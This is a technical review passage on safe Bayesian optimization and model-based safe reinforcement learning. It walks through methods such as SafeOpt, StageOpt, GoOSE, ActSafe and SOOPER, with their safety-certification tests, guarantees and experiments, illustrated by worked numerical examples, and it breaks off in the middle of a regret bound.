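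Choosing a very large $B$ for safety can prevent the learner from certifying any action beyond the seed. Suppose the learner uses only the Gaussian process to certify actions, with a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1. Cost is measured relative to the limit, so an action is safe if its cost is at most 0. The only seed has a cost of −0.6, and its correlation with the next setting is 0.98. Even if the learner knows the seed's cost exactly, its estimate for the next setting is −0.588, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.98^2}=0.199$. The upper bound, $-0.588+0.199\beta$, is at most 0 only if $\beta$ is below about 2.95. Since $\beta$ is never smaller than $B$, a learner with $B=3$ cannot leave the seed, however many readings it takes there.

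Fiedler and colleagues also warn of this kind of stall, and add that users have no good way to tell how large a cautious value of $B$ would be. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) also concludes that typical engineering knowledge doesn't currently yield a bound on the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) proposes estimating the norm from data instead. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) also estimates it, aiming for an overestimate, and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.

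A Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret but also hard to choose, so in practice Berkenkamp and colleagues certified settings from the Gaussian process alone. The safety proof still holds if $\beta$ is valid, but they could no longer prove that the learner explores the whole reachable set.

Fiedler and colleagues go the other way with an algorithm called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization). It uses a Gaussian process to decide what to test, but not to decide what is safe. If the noise in a reading is never larger than $E$, then a reading $y$ at $a'$ certifies every action $a$ with

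$$y+E+L\,d(a,a')\le\xi.$$

The true cost at $a'$ is at most $y+E$, so these actions are safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The factor $\beta$ now affects only exploration, so the user can adjust it without risking safety.

However, Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO explores far enough. They suspect that it fails in some unusual cases, though they saw none in their experiments. It can fail when the seed has little slack. Suppose the limit is 1, the seed's cost is 0.95, $E=0.1$, and the real noise never exceeds 0.05. The lowest possible reading is 0.90, and adding $E$ gives an upper bound of 1, so LoSBO can never certify another action. If the noise has zero mean, a learner that averages many readings could measure the cost almost exactly and, with $L=2$, certify actions nearly 0.025 away.

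## Choosing actions that enlarge the certified set

Even with valid confidence bounds and a connected safe region, the certified set grows only if the learner measures the actions that would extend it. A larger optimism bonus can make those actions attractive when the learner can mix them with a safe one. Several methods from Bayesian optimization, the search for a system's best setting when each test takes a lot of time or money, look for the informative actions directly, without such mixtures. They differ mainly in how much of the safe region they try to certify.

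### A round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, goes through four steps in each round:

1. Update the confidence intervals with the latest reading. The new interval for an action is the overlap of its old one and the one the data now give, so intervals never widen.
2. Certify every action $a$ that is close enough to a certified action $a'$, meaning that the highest plausible cost of $a'$ plus $L\,d(a,a')$ is within the limit.
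3. Pick out the certified actions that are worth measuring. An action is a possible maximizer if its highest plausible reward is at least as high as every certified action's lowest plausible reward. It is an expander if measuring it could certify something new.
4. Play whichever of these has the widest interval.

The test for an expander is the certification test with the lowest plausible cost in place of the highest. Action $a'$ is an expander in round $t$ if some uncertified action $a$ satisfies

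$$L^c_t(a')+L\,d(a,a')\le\xi,$$

where $L^c_t(a')$ is the lower end of the cost interval. SafeOpt is therefore optimistic about what a measurement could achieve and pessimistic about what is safe.

Take the eight-speed milling machine again, with known outputs. The operator has run only speed 1, so speeds 1 to 3 are certified. Suppose for simplicity that each further batch measures the temperature at its speed to within half a degree.

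| Round | Certified speeds | Expanders, with width of interval in degrees | Speed run | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | Speed 1 (6), speed 2 (18), speed 3 (20) | 3 | 67.5 to 68.5 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | Speed 2 (7.5), speed 3 (1), speed 4 (13) | 4 | 71.5 to 72.5 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | Speed 5 (11.5) | 5 | 74.5 to 75.5 |

In round 2 SafeOpt runs speed 4, which certifies speed 5. An operator who considers only output never runs speed 4. After round 3, even the lowest plausible temperature at speed 5 would not certify speed 6, because 74.5 + 6 = 80.5, which exceeds the limit. No expanders are left, and the operator stays on speed 5, the best reachable speed.

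### Why the set keeps growing

Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt plays only safe actions and eventually identifies one whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the reachable set $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. They prove this by tracking the certified set from one enlargement to the next.

Suppose the set has not changed for $n$ rounds. SafeOpt has then been measuring the same shrinking group of expanders and possible maximizers, always the most uncertain one. The widest interval in that group is at most

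$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\beta_t\,\gamma_t}{n}}.$$

Here $C$ depends on the noise, $\beta_t$ sets the width of the intervals, and $\gamma_t$ is the most information $t$ readings can give about the function. For common kernels, $\gamma_t$ grows slowly, so the width falls below $\varepsilon$ after about $C\beta_t\gamma_t/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

If the certified set is still missing part of the reachable set at that point, then, as before, some missing action $a$ is a single step from a certified action $a'$, so $c(a')+\varepsilon+L\,d(a,a')\le\xi$. The lowest plausible cost of $a'$ is at most its true cost, so $a'$ is an expander and its interval is narrower than $\varepsilon$. Its highest plausible cost is therefore below $c(a')+\varepsilon$, which is low enough to certify $a$ in the next round. The certified set can therefore stop growing only when it contains all of $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$.

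Each enlargement adds at least one action, so there are at most $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ of them. The total time is the smallest $t$ with

$$\frac{t}{\beta_t\gamma_t}\ge\frac{C\,\bigl(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\bigr)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The bound is very loose. With five reachable actions, noise of 0.5, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the 2015 formula for $\beta_t$ gives a bound of more than ten billion rounds. Later papers use a much smaller $\beta_t$. The guarantee also covers only the action that SafeOpt recommends at the end. Unlike the regret bounds for Safe-LUCB and OPLB, it doesn't limit the reward lost along the way.

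### The experiments of 2015

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, which is UCB restricted to the certified set, and with ordinary Gaussian-process UCB, which ignores the constraint.

The first test used the random functions on which Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck, each defined on a 50 by 50 grid of actions. Ordinary UCB found better actions than the best reachable one, but it sampled unsafe actions to do so, which SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely did. The score in each round was the best reward found so far. This favours SafeOpt, because measuring a poor action at the edge of the certified set uses up a round but doesn't lower the score. A score that added up the losses would have penalised SafeOpt for every such measurement. Sui and colleagues don't report how far the certified set grew in this test.

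They do report it for their two applications, as the share of the reachable set that each algorithm explored in 300 rounds. The film test used a public data set of 1,682 films and 943 users. Ratings from one group of users gave each film a list of 20 numbers, and a linear model then predicted a new user's ratings from those numbers. A recommendation counted as safe if the user had rated the film at or above the average of all ratings.

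In the spinal application, an action was a placement of two electrodes, described by four numbers, and the muscle response had to stay above a threshold. The model came from 351 stimulations of injured rats at 126 different placements. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB obtained very similar average responses.

In both applications where Sui and colleagues measured growth, Safe-UCB explored much of the reachable set and did not stall early. They show the shares explored only in bar charts, without numbers. The film model may partly explain the result, because in a linear model with 20 features, a rating for almost any film carries some information about the others, so Safe-UCB had less need to try films at the edge.

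### Several constraints, and a drone

Berkenkamp and colleagues' version of SafeOpt separates cost from reward and allows any number of constraints, each with its own Gaussian process. An action must pass the certification test on every constraint, but a different neighbour may provide the evidence for each one. An expander therefore only needs to be able to extend the set on one constraint.

The extended algorithm measures the action with the widest interval for any of the functions, including the reward. This works badly if the functions are on different scales. If output varies by hundreds of parts and temperature by tens of degrees, the widest interval will nearly always be one for output. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest dividing each width by the variation the model predicts for that function.

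In one test, the algorithm tuned two settings on a small commercial quadrotor that had to move one metre to the side. One setting controlled how hard the quadrotor corrected its position, and the other controlled how strongly it damped its speed. Some settings in the range would certainly have made it crash, and the starting pair was stable but performed poorly. Over 30 flights, the algorithm first tried settings close to the starting pair, then sampled the safe region coarsely, and finally searched more finely around the best settings. It found a pair that gave a smooth, fast response.

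In another experiment, the reward measured how closely the drone tracked its target, and the safety constraints were separate. The algorithm enlarged the certified set as far as it could. Without the constraints, the same search covered more settings and eventually tried an unsafe one.

### Expanding first and optimizing afterwards

SafeOpt alternates between enlarging the set and looking for the maximum. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) separates these into two stages. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first measures only expanders, each time choosing the one with the widest constraint interval, until all those intervals are narrower than $\varepsilon$. It then runs ordinary UCB on the reward within the certified set.

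The separation avoids comparing uncertainty about reward with uncertainty about safety, and it also improves the search for the maximum. Suppose two certified actions have plausible rewards of 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7. Either could be the maximizer. SafeOpt measures the second because its interval is wider, whereas UCB tries the first because its upper bound is higher.

StageOpt's expansion stage is guaranteed to certify all of $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ within a time bound of the same form as SafeOpt's. Its optimization stage is then guaranteed to find an action within any chosen distance $\zeta$ of the best one in that set, in a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as $1/\zeta^2$.

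Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt and SafeOpt on random functions over a 25 by 25 grid of actions, using 30 combinations of reward and safety functions with ten seeds each. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and StageOpt's expansion stage ended when the certified set had not grown for ten rounds, or after 80 rounds at the latest. With a single safety function and ordinary readings, the two algorithms performed similarly. Across all the settings, StageOpt's certified set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt reached good actions sooner. However, the safety functions varied only a tenth as much as the reward, which put SafeOpt at a disadvantage unless the researchers rescaled its intervals.

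They also used StageOpt to choose stimulation patterns for a patient with paralysed arms and legs who was relearning to grip, over 564 trials in ten weeks. StageOpt applied no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its choices clearly outperformed the physicians' best pattern. The experiment had only one patient and no control, and the method assumes that the response to a given pattern stays the same throughout. If the patient was recovering anyway, some of the improvement may not have come from the choice of pattern.

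### Certifying actions that nobody needs

In that clinical test, the physicians judged that the certified set reached its full extent between trials 300 and 400. Hundreds of trials are a burden on a patient, so it matters whether all of them are necessary. Turchetta and colleagues object that SafeOpt and StageOpt certify the entire reachable set even when most of it cannot contain the optimum.

To illustrate the objection, suppose the milling machine can also run in reverse, with the same temperatures as in the forward direction, but the operator knows that no reverse speed produces an output above 0.1. The reverse speeds continue the scale below speed 1, and each step again changes the temperature by at most 6 degrees. Given the readings at speed 1, the second reverse speed could run at anything from 45 to 75 degrees. It is certified, and its interval is 30 degrees wide, compared with 20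 at speed 3, so SafeOpt runs it first. SafeOpt also runs the third and fourth reverse speeds before it finishes, although none of the three batches could have led to a useful speed.

The waste grows with the number of dials. A certified range on one dial has two ends, while a certified square of 25 by 25 settings on two dials has 96 settings along its edge. If the optimum lies beyond one short part of that edge, the learner gains nothing by measuring the rest.

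Bottero and colleagues also argue that it is wasteful to learn the whole reachable set before looking for the optimum in it. It is hard to avoid this waste without returning to plain optimism, which can fail to explore the edge of the certified set at all.

### GoOSE

Turchetta and colleagues propose GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), which can be added to any existing optimizer that ignores safety. The optimizer, for example UCB, suggests an action. Unlike in plain optimism, the optimizer may choose any action that the learner might still be able to certify with a margin of $\varepsilon$.

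If the suggested action is certified, the learner plays it. If not, GoOSE looks for certified actions whose measurement could certify it. When no single measurement could do so, GoOSE first tries to certify an intermediate action. It measures the most uncertain of the certified actions that could help, and repeats this until the learner has certified the suggestion or ruled it out. The optimizer then makes its next suggestion.

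On the milling machine, let the margin be 1 degree. UCB first suggests speed 7, whose output of 0.97 is the highest among speeds that might still be certifiable. The only expander that could certify it directly is speed 3, since 55 + 24 = 79. After a batch at speed 3, the relevant expander is speed 4, and then speed 5. The batch at speed 5 rules out speeds 6 and 7. UCB then suggests speed 5, which is certified, and the operator keeps running it. GoOSE uses three batches to measure temperatures, and it never runs the machine in reverse because no reverse speed looks better than speed 2.

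GoOSE thus uses optimism to choose goals and a separate rule to expand the certified set. ROFUL, the linear-bandit method, also starts from an optimistic choice outside the certified set, but it needs a line of actions leading to that choice. GoOSE only needs certified actions that provide information about it.

The margin $\varepsilon$ also determines when the learner gives up on an action. In the original three-action example, an optimizer that knows the rewards suggests C, but the learner can measure C's cost only by playing B, which earns 0.3 less than A. The learner plays B until C's highest plausible cost is at most the limit of 0.5, or gives up on C once its lowest plausible cost plus $\varepsilon$ is above 0.5. The table uses $\varepsilon=0.1$, the same confidence intervals as before, and readings that average their true value.

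| True cost of C | Result | Plays of B | Reward lost compared with playing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Certified | 115 | 35 |
| 0.45 | Could go either way | 1,840 | 550 |
| 0.5 | Given up | 460 | 138 |
| 0.6 | Given up | 115 | 35 |

The learner also gives up on C if its cost is between 0.45 and 0.5, even though C is feasible in that range. A smaller margin would narrow the range, but the borderline case would take longer, about 7,400 plays with a margin of 0.05.

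Turchetta and colleagues prove that GoOSE plays only safe actions with high probability. They also prove that it needs at most about as many safety measurements as full expansion, and it makes that many only if the optimizer's suggestions require them. In all other rounds, GoOSE plays what the optimizer would have played if it had been given a suitable safe set containing all of $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ at the start. So if the optimizer's average regret goes to zero without constraints, GoOSE's average regret against the best action in $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ also goes to zero.

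Experiments compared GoOSE, using UCB as its optimizer, with SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions of one variable and 10 of two variables. GoOSE's average regret fell faster in both cases, and its advantage was larger with two variables. But the same function served as both reward and constraint, so the lowest safe rewards were at the edge of the safe region. This is close to the worst case for methods that measure along the edge. The results show that such measurements can be very wasteful, but not how wasteful they are when the reward is a separate function.

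GoOSE can also plan routes. In simulations based on terrain maps of Mars, a rover had to find a safe path to a goal without climbing slopes steeper than 25 degrees. Over 64 scenarios on 16 maps, GoOSE found a first path with 30 per cent as many measurements as a method that explores everything. An earlier goal-directed method needed 38 per cent. The rover drove much less while exploring with that earlier method, but the method is not guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

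In all these tests, Turchetta and colleagues set the interval width by a rule of thumb and used only the Gaussian process to certify actions, so the proofs do not strictly apply to these tests.

### Measuring what matters for the optimum

GoOSE pursues one suggestion at a time, whereas Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, consider all possible optima together. They study learners that may take readings in one set of actions but want to predict a function's values in another. For safe optimization, the readings must come from the certified set. The targets are all actions, certified or not, that might be safe and whose highest plausible reward is at least the best guaranteed reward in the certified set.

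They analyse two rules for choosing a reading. ITL (information-based transductive learning) picks the one expected to give the most information about the targets as a group. VTL, the variance-based version, picks the one that most reduces the sum of the variances at the targets. For a Gaussian process, a reading at $x$ reduces the variance at a target $z$ by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

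Suppose the certified set is an interval and the only target $z$ lies beyond its right end. The constraint has a standard deviation of 1 at $z$ and at the left end, and 0.8 at the right end. Its value at $z$ has a correlation of 0.7 with its value at the right end and 0.1 with its value at the left end. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A rule that measures the most uncertain action measures the left end, which reduces the variance at $z$ from 1 to 0.99. VTL measures the right end, which reduces it to 0.65.

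Readings from inside the certified set may never remove all the uncertainty about an action outside it. Hübotter and colleagues therefore split the variance at a target into two parts. The irreducible part would remain even if the learner knew the function perfectly everywhere it may measure. In the earlier example of a seed with a correlation of 0.98 to the next setting, this part corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.199. The reducible part shrinks as data accumulate, and with ITL or VTL it goes to zero at every target for common kernels. The bound on it is tighter when the learner can gain less total information about the targets from its readings, as with a small group of targets.

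The learner therefore eventually finds an action within any chosen distance of the best one in the largest reachable set. As with the other methods, every action it plays is safe with high probability. The result doesn't require a Lipschitz constant and extends to continuous parameters.

Hübotter and colleagues tested both rules on a one-variable problem, a two-variable problem and the tuning of a quadcopter's controller. They averaged results over 10 runs for the first two problems and 25 for the quadcopter. On all three, ITL and VTL matched or beat the other safe methods, including a version of SafeOpt that knew the true Lipschitz constants. VTL was usually slightly ahead, and neither rule broke a constraint. Hübotter and colleagues attribute the gains over SafeOpt to better-aimed exploration and less cautious expansion, but the experiments do not separate the two causes.

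### Information about safety

To certify an action, the learner has to know whether its cost is within the limit, and the exact cost matters less. Bottero and colleagues therefore base their method on the learner's uncertainty about whether each action is safe, which they measure by the entropy of that yes-or-no variable. The entropy is highest, at 0.69, when both answers are equally likely. It falls to 0.44 when the estimated cost is one standard deviation from the limit, and to 0.11 at two.

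Their exploration rule, ISE (information-theoretic safe exploration), picks the certified action whose reading is expected to reduce this entropy most at some other action. The rule gives little weight to an action that is almost certainly unsafe, even if its exact cost is very uncertain. The full algorithm, ISE-BO, also calculates how much each reading would reveal about the highest attainable reward, using the rule that stalls on its own. It scores each action by the larger of the two amounts and plays the one with the highest score.

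Bottero and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of actions and a slightly simplified version of the reward rule, ISE-BO certifies the best reachable action and reduces the uncertainty about its reward below any chosen level.

On 50 random problems with two variables, ISE-BO did about as well as SafeOpt, whether the reward and the constraint were the same function or independent ones. It did better on problems designed to require its strengths. In one of these, a function of one variable served as both reward and constraint. A local optimum was to the left of the seed, and the best safe action was to the right, beyond a long stretch where the function stayed just above the safety threshold. ISE-BO first learned about the local optimum, then measured the stretch precisely enough to cross it. SafeOpt took longer if its Lipschitz constant was too low or too high, and the reward-only rule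 spent most of its time near the local optimum.

In another of these problems, readings were noisier in some places than in others. If two actions each have a standard deviation of 1, a reading with noise of 0.1 removes 99 per cent of the variance at its action, while a reading with noise of 1 removes only half. SafeOpt ranks the two actions equally because it compares only the widths of their intervals, whereas ISE selects the one with the more precise reading. In tests with four and six variables, where two equally good optima lay in regions with different noise, ISE-BO found good actions in fewer rounds than methods modelled on StageOpt.

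ISE-BO only partly answers the objection about waste. It starts searching for the maximum before it has certified everything, but its safety term doesn't take reward into account. It would still run the milling machine in reverse if the expected information about which reverse speeds are safe were large enough. Hübotter and colleagues report that ITL and VTL outperform ISE in their two-variable test, but they describe the version of ISE they used as one that only expands the set, so their comparison doesn't establish how ITL and VTL perform against ISE-BO.

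### When full expansion is still worth its cost

GoOSE, ITL and VTL save measurements only if the learner can rule out some actions because their reward is too low. If the operator had no idea what the reverse speeds produce, the optimum might be among them, and any of these methods could end up exploring them. This is why GoOSE's worst-case bound is no better than that of full expansion.

Ruling actions out also requires valid confidence intervals for reward. If the interval at an uncertified action is too low, a targeted learner can discard that action even if it is the optimum. The learner stays safe, but it may never take the readings that would certify the action. StageOpt's expansion stage doesn't use the reward model, so the same mistake would not keep the action out of the certified set.

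Finally, the operator may need the certified set for more than one purpose. If the machine makes a different part next month, the best speed may change while the motor's temperature at each speed stays the same. An operator who has certified every reachable speed can start optimizing for the new part at once, whereas one who used GoOSE may have to go back to measuring temperatures. Sui and colleagues point out that a separate expansion stage also helps in the clinical setting, because during that stage the therapist only has to ask whether a pattern is comfortable and can measure its benefit later.

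## Enlarging a set of policies in reinforcement learning

SafeOpt and the methods that followed it certify the safety of settings such as a cutting speed or the two gains of a drone's controller. A policy chooses an action in every state the system may enter, and a neural-network policy can have hundreds of thousands of parameters, so a learner cannot list every policy and mark the safe ones. It also has to predict costs over a whole episode, in which an early action affects every later state.

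One advantage policies have over separate settings is that they all run on the same dynamics. Learning how much a fast batch heats a motor already at 70 degrees helps the operator predict the cost of every policy that runs a fast batch at that temperature. Recent methods therefore learn a model of the dynamics and use it to work out the costs of policies.

In the version that As and colleagues study, the next state is $f(s,a)$ plus Gaussian noise, and only $f$ is unknown. The learner's model gives a prediction of the next state and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$ after $n$ episodes. For any plausible model $\tilde f$, the error in the predicted cost of a policy $\pi$ satisfies

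$$\bigl|V_c(\pi;\tilde f)-V_c(\pi)\bigr|\;\le\;K_n\,\mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Bigr],$$

where $T$ is now the number of steps in an episode, and $K_n$ grows with $T$, the largest cost per step and the width of the confidence intervals.

The sum runs over the states that $\pi$ visits, so the learner can predict $\pi$'s cost accurately once it has good data along that path. A learner that chooses policies only for their reward gets data along the paths of those policies. If the best policy passes through other states, its cost can stay uncertain, as the cost of C did while the learner played A in the three-action example.

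### How far one safe policy can vouch for another

ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, starts from a seed of safe policies and enlarges it with the test given earlier, $P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le\xi$, where $P_n(\pi')$ is the highest plausible cost of a certified policy $\pi'$. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the two policies' actions in state $s_t$. The distance is then

$$D(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb E_{\pi'}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Bigl[\min\{L_c\|\Delta_t\|,\,2C_{\max}\}+T\,C_{\max}\min\Bigl\{\frac{L_f\|\Delta_t\|}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}},\,1\Bigr\}\Bigr].$$

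$L_c$ and $L_f$ limit how fast the cost and the dynamics change with the action, and $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost per step. The first term is the direct effect on cost. The second accounts for a different next state, which in the worst case could raise the cost of every remaining step.

The second term makes the test very conservative. Suppose an episode has 10 steps, $C_{\max}$, $L_c$ and $L_f$ are all 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two policies' actions differ by $\Delta$ at every step, the distance is $10\times(\Delta+100\Delta)=1{,}010\Delta$. If a certified policy has a slack of 1, a tenth of the highest possible cost, the test can use it to certify only policies whose actions differ from its own by less than 0.001. With 100 steps, the same slack allows a difference of about 0.00001.

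Less noise makes the steps even smaller, because noise blurs the effect of a small change in action and so makes the two policies likely to reach similar states. As the noise goes to zero, the value of $D$ for even a tiny change approaches its value for a change that could lead to entirely different states.

$D$ averages over the states that $\pi'$ visits under the true dynamics, which the learner doesn't know. The learner could instead use the largest difference between the two policies' actions in any state, but that would shorten the steps further.

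### Seeking uncertainty first and reward afterwards

ActSafe has two stages. In the first it ignores the reward and picks the certified policy whose path looks most uncertain:

$$\pi_n=\arg\max_{\pi\in S_n}\ \max_{\tilde f}\ \mathbb E_{\pi,\tilde f}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\|\Bigr].$$

The inner maximum is over all plausible models, so ActSafe is still optimistic, but about how much it will learn. If some plausible model predicts that a policy will reach unfamiliar states, ActSafe plans as if it will. After a fixed number of episodes, it moves to the second stage and looks for the certified policy with the highest reward.

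As and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.8 that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy ActSafe runs keeps its expected cost within the limit. To describe how far the certified set grows, let one expansion add every policy $\pi$ for which some policy $\pi'$ already in the set satisfies

$$V_c(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le\xi-\varepsilon.$$

Let $\mathcal R_H^\varepsilon(S_0)$ be the set after $H$ expansions from the seed, and let $n^*$ be the smallest number of episodes for which

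$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4}\;\ge\;\frac{(H+1)\,T^6\,C^4\,K}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

As for SafeOpt, $\beta$ sets the width of the confidence intervals and $\gamma$ is the most information the data can give about the unknown function. $C$ and $K$ collect terms for the size of rewards and costs, the number of state variables and the noise. From episode $n^*$ on,

$$\max_{\pi\in\mathcal R_H^\varepsilon(S_0)}V_r(\pi)-V_r(\tilde\pi_n)\le\varepsilon,$$

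where $\tilde\pi_n$ is the certified policy with the highest worst-case reward.

The proof follows the same plan as SafeOpt's. Because ActSafe keeps running the most uncertain policy, the uncertainty along every certified policy's path eventually becomes small enough to estimate that policy's cost to within $\varepsilon$. All policies one expansion away then pass the test. Repeating this $H$ times certifies all of $\mathcal R_H^\varepsilon(S_0)$.

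SafeOpt's bound depends on the number of reachable actions, which is finite. Policies with continuous actions can't be counted this way, so the theorem fixes $H$ in advance and covers only the policies that can be reached in $H$ expansions. In the 10-step example, changing every action by 0.5 takes at least about 500 expansions if the slack never exceeds 1. With that many expansions, one state variable, rewards of at most 1, an initial model uncertainty of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the right-hand side of the condition on $n^*$ is above 100 billion. Doubling the episode length multiplies it by 64, without counting the extra expansions that smaller steps require.

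The guarantee also applies only to the policy that ActSafe recommends at the end. During the first stage the learner may earn almost nothing.

### Pendulum, cart-pole and camera images

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian-process models on two standard tasks. In one, the learner swings a pendulum upright without exceeding a limit on its angular velocity. In the other, it swings up a pole hinged to a cart while keeping the cart near the centre of its track. The learner explored for ten episodes, then used its model to plan the swing-up.

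ActSafe incurred no cost while exploring. A version that used the model's average prediction instead of a pessimistic one violated the constraints, as did OpAx, an exploration algorithm that ignores safety. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than both. All three methods explored to gain information, so the test supports pessimism about cost but doesn't show whether a reward-seeking learner would have stalled.

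Gaussian processes become impractical with large amounts of data, so As and colleagues use an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same data, for control from camera images. Where the networks disagree, the learner treats the dynamics as uncertain and adds a penalty to the predicted cost. The method also replaces the distance test with a direct test that admits any policy whose cost is within the limit under every plausible model.

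As and colleagues state that the direct test gives a smaller set than the original one. This doesn't follow from the definitions, because a policy can pass the direct test without having a close neighbour that is already certified. Any policy that passes is safe if the set of plausible models contains the true one. But the proof that the set grows applies to the chain of neighbours, so it doesn't automatically extend to the direct test.

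The camera tests used Safety-Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. The cost limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, and each run lasted five million steps. A network with random initial weights cannot certify anything, so every method first collected data for 200,000 steps (200 full episodes, or 4 per cent of the run) with no penalty for unsafe behaviour.

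After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than three other methods over ten seeds. One of these, an earlier model-based method called LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward than ActSafe. The results were similar with Doggo, a four-legged robot. On a simulated humanoid that had to walk through a field of poles, ActSafe violated the constraints far less often than OpAx and earned a competitive reward, though the humanoid started with a ready-made walking policy.

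### Greedy and optimistic learners with sparse rewards

The tests most relevant to the argument against optimism have sparse rewards, which give the learner little or no guidance towards the goal. As and colleagues made the rewards sparse in three Safety-Gym tasks. In the button task, for example, the robot earned a reward only when it was within 0.1 units of the button, not for moving closer to it.

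ActSafe did substantially better on all three tasks than a greedy version that collected data by pursuing the reward alone, with no bonus for uncertainty. ActSafe broke the constraint only once, in the goal task. The greedy version's failure is weak evidence about optimism, because greedy learners also get stuck in problems without constraints.

A fourth test, again on the cart-pole swing-up, did include an optimistic learner. The task gave a reward only when the pole was upright and the cart near the centre, penalised large actions, and set a cost limit of 100 per 1,000 steps.

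| Method | How it explores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Seeks uncertainty first, reward afterwards | Best policy of the four |
| Optimistic | Adds a bonus for model uncertainty to the reward | Non-trivial policy, but worse than ActSafe's |
| Greedy | Pursues the reward alone | No non-trivial policy |
| Uniform | Takes random actions | No non-trivial policy |

The optimistic learner was at a disadvantage but didn't stall completely. Its bonus also rewarded uncertainty about the dynamics, the same uncertainty that limits the certified set. It was therefore closer to the enlarged-bonus methods for linear bandits than to plain optimism, and would be expected to certify new policies as a side effect.

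The constraint may not explain the optimistic learner's disadvantage. That learner weighs reward against uncertainty from the start, so the penalty for large actions applies to it from the start, whereas ActSafe ignores the penalty throughout its first stage. The penalty could hold the optimistic learner back even without a cost limit. Running both methods without the limit, or measuring how far each certified set grew, would help separate the two explanations.

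The constraint made exploration easier in one respect. On the same task, a million steps of pure exploration were enough for ActSafe to learn the dynamics adequately, but not for OpAx. OpAx recovered an optimal policy with 1.25 million steps. As and colleagues attribute the difference to ActSafe having a smaller region to explore, so that it reached rewarding states sooner. OpAx violated the constraints in both runs.

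### SOOPER and its fallback

Wendl and colleagues object that a separate expansion stage makes the learner train a policy unrelated to its task and allows arbitrarily low reward during that stage. Their algorithm, SOOPER (safe online optimism for pessimistic expansion in reinforcement learning), pursues reward and information together.

The learner starts from a safe but mediocre prior policy, which may come from a simulator or from recorded data. In each episode it runs a new policy and keeps a running total of the cost. Before each action, it adds to this total the highest cost it would expect from taking that action and then following the prior policy to the end. If the sum is below the limit, it takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the prior policy for the rest of the episode.

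Suppose the operator may cause at most 10 units of wear in a shift of ten batches. The first five batches have caused 5 units. A fast batch adds at most 2 units, and each slow batch after it adds at most 0.6. The operator can run the sixth batch fast, because total wear would be at most $5+2+4\times0.6=9.4$. That batch adds 1.5 units, bringing the total to 6.5. A fast seventh batch could now bring the total to $6.5+2+3\times0.6=10.3$, so the operator runs the remaining four batches slowly.

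The data from that fast batch still help. If the operator later establishes that a fast batch adds at most 1.6 units, the sum for the seventh batch becomes 9.9, and the next shift can run one more fast batch. SOOPER likewise enlarges its certified set by delaying the switch, and it doesn't need to compare pairs of policies.

SOOPER's fallback resembles the one in GoSafe, but it tracks accumulated cost instead of the distance from an unsafe state. Unlike a fixed safety filter, it becomes less restrictive as the model improves.

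### Planning up to the switch

SOOPER plans in its learned model, where a simulated episode ends as soon as the learner would fall back on the prior policy. The learner then receives a final reward equal to the lowest plausible reward the prior policy would earn from that point. If this final reward is 3 units and another safe route earns 5, planning favours the other route. The simulated problem has no separate constraint, so ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms can solve it.

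The objective adds a bonus for uncertainty at every step:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\tilde r_t\Bigr]+(b_1+b_2)\,\mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,u_t\Bigr].$$

Here $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later steps, $\tilde r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ including any final payment, and $u_t$ is the model's uncertainty at that step. The weight $b_1$ is large enough to make up for errors in predicted reward, as in ordinary optimism. The weight $b_2$ makes up for the reward the learner loses by switching to the prior policy too early.

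For example, suppose a familiar route is worth 5 and has a total uncertainty of 0.1, while a second route, which soon triggers the fallback, is worth 4 and has a total uncertainty of 1. If the combined weight on uncertainty is 1, the familiar route scores 5.1 and the second scores 5, so the learner keeps taking the familiar route. If the weight is 3, the scores are 5.3 and 7, so the learner takes the second route. It gathers data there and can switch to the fallback later next time.

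This is the same remedy as the larger bonus in linear bandits, except that the learner uses the fallback to run a safe opening section of an uncertain policy, instead of using a mixture to play a safe fraction of an uncertain action.

### The regret bound and its assumptions

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER meets the limit on expected cost in every episode and that its regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order

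$$\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt N,$$

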